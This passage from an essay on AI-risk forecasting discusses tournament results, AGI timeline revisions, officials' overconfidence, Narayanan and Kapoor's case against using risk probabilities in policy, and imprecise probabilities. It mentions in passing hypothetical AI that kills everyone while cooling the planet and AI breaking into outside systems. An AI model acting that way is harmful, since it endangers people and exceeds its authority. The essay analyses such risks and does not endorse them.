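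The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their risk estimates for 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, so deferring to the tournament's most accurate participants cannot settle the argument over AI risk. The result is weaker evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, because 38 questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly, and many of them had nothing to do with AI.

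More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

More recent forecasts show a similar pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, as was Todd in his own forecasts from March 2025. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Many people had discounted the leaders' forecasts because leaders benefit from high expectations, but doing so would have been a mistake in this period. These comparisons are about AI progress, so they don't show whether the same leaders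 are right about the danger from AI.

### How AGI forecasts have changed since 2022

In 2022 Beckstead gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2043. The following year Open Philanthropy's judges gave between about 10% and about 45%. Some forecasters now expect comparable systems within about a year. The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts repeatedly:

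| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding arrives 3–5 years later than the group's earlier model predicted |
| Early 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates become slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 |

The first two revisions come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that better evidence had left the group "somewhat more confident".

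Less than three months later, the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would probably meet Beckstead's definition of AGI once companies had used it to transform the economy. The group therefore gives roughly even odds that a technology close to Beckstead's AGI will arrive within 14 months, whereas Beckstead thought AGI 20% likely within 20 years.

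Their main evidence was a report by METR, which had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either METR's estimate is too high, or the model's forecast was overconfident while its makers were becoming more confident in the model.

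Outsiders cannot easily check which, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. The company said the evidence was proprietary and could help competitors, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google point the other way, because AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' real work than its benchmark results suggest, and the gap is growing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the revisions go in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

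The group's record on its own scenario is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Most earlier forecasts, by contrast, had underestimated the pace of progress.

These are changes of opinion, and nobody can score the funders' dates yet. If AGI arrived in 2028, Beckstead's 20% estimate would score 0.64 on that question, and Open Philanthropy's judges would score between about 0.30 and 0.81. But events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so a single bad score would be weak evidence about his judgement.

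The November forecast will be easier to judge, since 2027 ends in 13 months. But it is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so if companies or governments slow development and the predicted AI doesn't arrive, people could argue about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met. Other warnings can't be scored. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, told an audience in November that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people. If none has happened by next May, we won't be able to tell whether he was wrong, because he could have meant 5% or 40%.

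A change in when people expect AGI also changes their estimate of the overall risk, even if their conditional estimate stays the same. Beckstead's figures in 2022 implied about a 39% chance of AGI by 2070, and so about a 6% risk from AGI built by then. Someone who kept his conditional estimate of 15% but now thought there was a 95% chance of AGI by 2070 would put the risk at about 14%.

### Overconfidence among national security officials

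Most decision-makers have never had their forecasts scored. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* is the largest test of such people. Friedman worked with military colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States and with the NATO Defense College in Rome, whose students include colonels, diplomats and intelligence officers. The colleges ran the survey as part of their courses, and more than 90% of students took part in most year groups. This avoids most of the selection effect that weakens voluntary surveys such as the Barometer.

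Participants estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, so Friedman could score the answers immediately. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have received for answering 50% to everything. The statements they considered more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but they were so overconfident that 96% of them would have improved their scores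 by making every answer less certain.

Officials were still overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Their forecasts were more overconfident than their answers about facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

Officials also tended to give too high a probability to whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110%. An interviewer could check for this bias by asking some officials for the probability that an AI catastrophe happens, and others for the probability that none does.

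About two minutes of training improved the officials' scores. A randomly selected group read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all would have done better with less certainty. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the trained officials still did slightly worse than that, but the training had closed about 40% of the gap. Nearly all the improvement came from greater caution. Each official took the survey only once, so Friedman couldn't test whether the effect lasted.

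These were quick answers to a survey, and officials may do better when they analyse a real decision carefully. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident.

His advice also needs adapting for AI risk. He suggests treating an event that seems unlikely as closer to 40% likely than 10%. That makes sense in a survey where many of the unlikely-sounding statements were true, but raising every official's 1% estimate of extinction to nearly 40% would be absurd. For a rare event, correcting for overconfidence might mean that someone who says 1% should be open to both 0.1% and 10%. The study gives more reason to widen officials' ranges than to raise their central estimates of catastrophe.

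### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor begin with a government's duty to justify what it does. Unlike someone betting on a horse, a government that stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download has to explain to the people it burdens why the restriction is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they argue that nobody can justify a probability of AI catastrophe well enough to meet that standard.

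Insurers justify their estimate of a driver's risk with a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, such as drivers of the same age in the same city. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

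A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalents for AI are calculations that assume AGI will need about as much computing power as a human brain. Even if that assumption were correct, it would not show whether people could control AGI.

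That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. The reasons participants wrote down resembled ordinary speculation. For example, they discussed whether AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

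#### Whether anyone can show skill at forecasting rare events

A good record might still justify trusting someone's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show skill with very small probabilities. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the two forecasters differ slightly on one event in a hundred and agree on the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably telling them apart would take around a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another standard measure, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

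Those figures exaggerate the problem because they assume that the two people forecast different events and that few of the events are rare. Suppose both forecast the same 1,000 rare events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 1%. The second forecaster says 1% each time, so she expects ten events to happen, but only about five will. If 1% were right, the chance of five or fewer would be only about 7%. The error would be even easier to detect if someone said 1% for each of 1,000 one-in-a-million events, because she would expect ten to happen and almost certainly see none.

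Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates small risks in general, but they would have to use ordinary events, such as bank failures or severe earthquakes. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting those events carries over to AI. They point out that we would not believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year, even if that person had an excellent record on elections. The tournament results support their doubt, since accuracy on nearer-term questions was not correlated with any particular view of long-term risk.

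Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also discourages very low estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons estimates might be too low, but think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

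Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers gain little from the numbers anyway. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They would reserve that label for someone with an estimate about a thousand times lower. In their view, officials turn experts' numbers back into the vague fears that produced them.

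### Whether governments can decide without a probability

Decision-makers who refuse to state a probability still make decisions that depend on it. Suppose a ban on downloadable AI models would cost society $10 billion and remove one hundredth of the risk of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe without the ban, the expected benefit is *p* × 0.01 × $10 trillion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 10%. An official who considers only these costs and benefits, and rejects the ban, is acting as if *p* is below 10%. She may never have thought about that number, and nobody can ask her to defend it because she hasn't stated it.

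Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that she rejected the ban because its supporters had not justified it, however large the risk. Courts treat defendants this way, and many people want governments to treat citizens the same way. But the rule also affects who bears the risk, and if the supporters were right, people would die from a risk they had not agreed to take. How much evidence a government should require before restricting a dangerous activity is partly a moral question, and the answer should probably depend on how many people might die.

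One reader of the essay asked whether the uncertainty applies equally to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. That claim is also a judgement about the probability of an event with no precedent. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure which policies raise it.

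Another reader's comment strengthens their case. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. For asteroids, it can calculate the danger without any action, then subtract the effect of a defence. AI has no such baseline, because companies that want useful products already work on making their systems follow instructions. In the example of the ban, "one hundredth" is as much a guess as *p*, and usually gets far less scrutiny.

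Stating a number gives critics something definite to dispute. This is a good reason not to abandon numbers altogether, but it doesn't show that an official's estimate of 10% is accurate enough to justify a law.

### Replacing one number with a range

A milder objection is that it is reasonable to think in probabilities, but a single exact figure misrepresents vague evidence. Two academic reviewers made this their main complaint about Tom Davidson's statistical method for forecasting when AGI will be developed.

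Some philosophers and statisticians respond with imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief as a range with no best guess inside it. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2030. Someone whose probability is "30% to 70%" would buy it below $30, sell it above $70, and do neither in between.

Giving a range of probabilities is an honest way to represent weak evidence, but it can lead to odd decisions. Suppose a decision-maker can buy a ticket for $45 that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2030. She declines because her probability might be as low as 30%. She is then offered a second ticket for $45 that pays $100 if AGI does *not* arrive by 2030, and she declines because that probability might also be too low. Together the tickets cost $90 and were certain to pay $100, so she has turned down a guaranteed $10. Anyone with a single probability would have bought at least one of them.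 A funding committee could make the same mistake by rejecting a programme that helps only if AGI comes early, then another that helps only if it comes late.

She could avoid this by considering both offers together, and a committee could do the same by comparing whole budgets instead of single grants. But if the cheapest ticket were the only offer, she would still have to decide whether to buy it, and she couldn't decide that from a range that includes the price.

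The opposite mistake is to treat a single figure as the value the person finds most plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scoring rules encourage someone with a wide range of possible estimates to report the mean. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 0.1%, 1% and 40% are equally likely to be right. The median is 1%, but the mean, which is the fair betting price, is 13.7%. A legislator who hears "13.7%" would not guess that the forecaster sees a two-thirds chance that the right figure is 1% or less. Reporting the range with the number prevents that misunderstanding.

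Ranges are most useful in policy when officials first calculate the risk at which each measure becomes worthwhile. The ban on downloadable models was worthwhile only if the risk was above 10%. Suppose a rule that makes companies report accidents costs $10 million and removes one thousandth of the same risk. That rule is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. A committee whose members' estimates run from 0.5% to 8% can adopt the reporting rule and reject the ban without agreeing on a number. If one member says 30%, the reporting rule still passes, and the members know they need to argue about the ban.

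Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to this. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who raised the question of uncertainty pointed out that officials should also check whether those policies would be enough if the risk is high.

### Which uses of a record survive

Many uses of a record of estimates do not require the estimates to be accurate. A senator's estimate of 2% can help a campaigner choose an argument, or help a colleague predict the senator's vote, even if the true risk is 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not count against these uses.

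They also exempt private decisions, accepting that forecasts may help companies and others who do not have to justify themselves to the public. A foundation deciding how to spend its own money can therefore act on its best guess, as the Future Fund intended to. The exemption applies less clearly when a foundation spends that money on lobbying for laws, because the government still has to justify them.

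The objection succeeds against a legislator who defends a costly restriction by quoting a survey's median. The Barometer's 33% shows that experienced security professionals take loss of control seriously, but it does not show that the chance is near 33%. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys of researchers that report only combined figures, and should ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence. By that standard, Carlsmith's six premises are much more useful to a government than a median from 111 people, although his overall probability is no easier to verify. A legislator could reject one premise, keep the others and explain the decision to voters.

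The objection applies least to forecasts of nearer events, because anyone can check them. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's economic effects and its performance on realistic tasks, if the questions are clear and the tests measure something that matters. They mention a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. They agree with the forecast but think it means little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

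An interviewer who records an official's estimate of the probability of catastrophe could therefore add five or ten questions that will have answers within a year, such as whether a named company will report that its AI broke into an outside system. If 20 officials each answer ten questions, the interviewer can check by next December whether they are overconfident as a group, and tell them the result before asking about catastrophe again.
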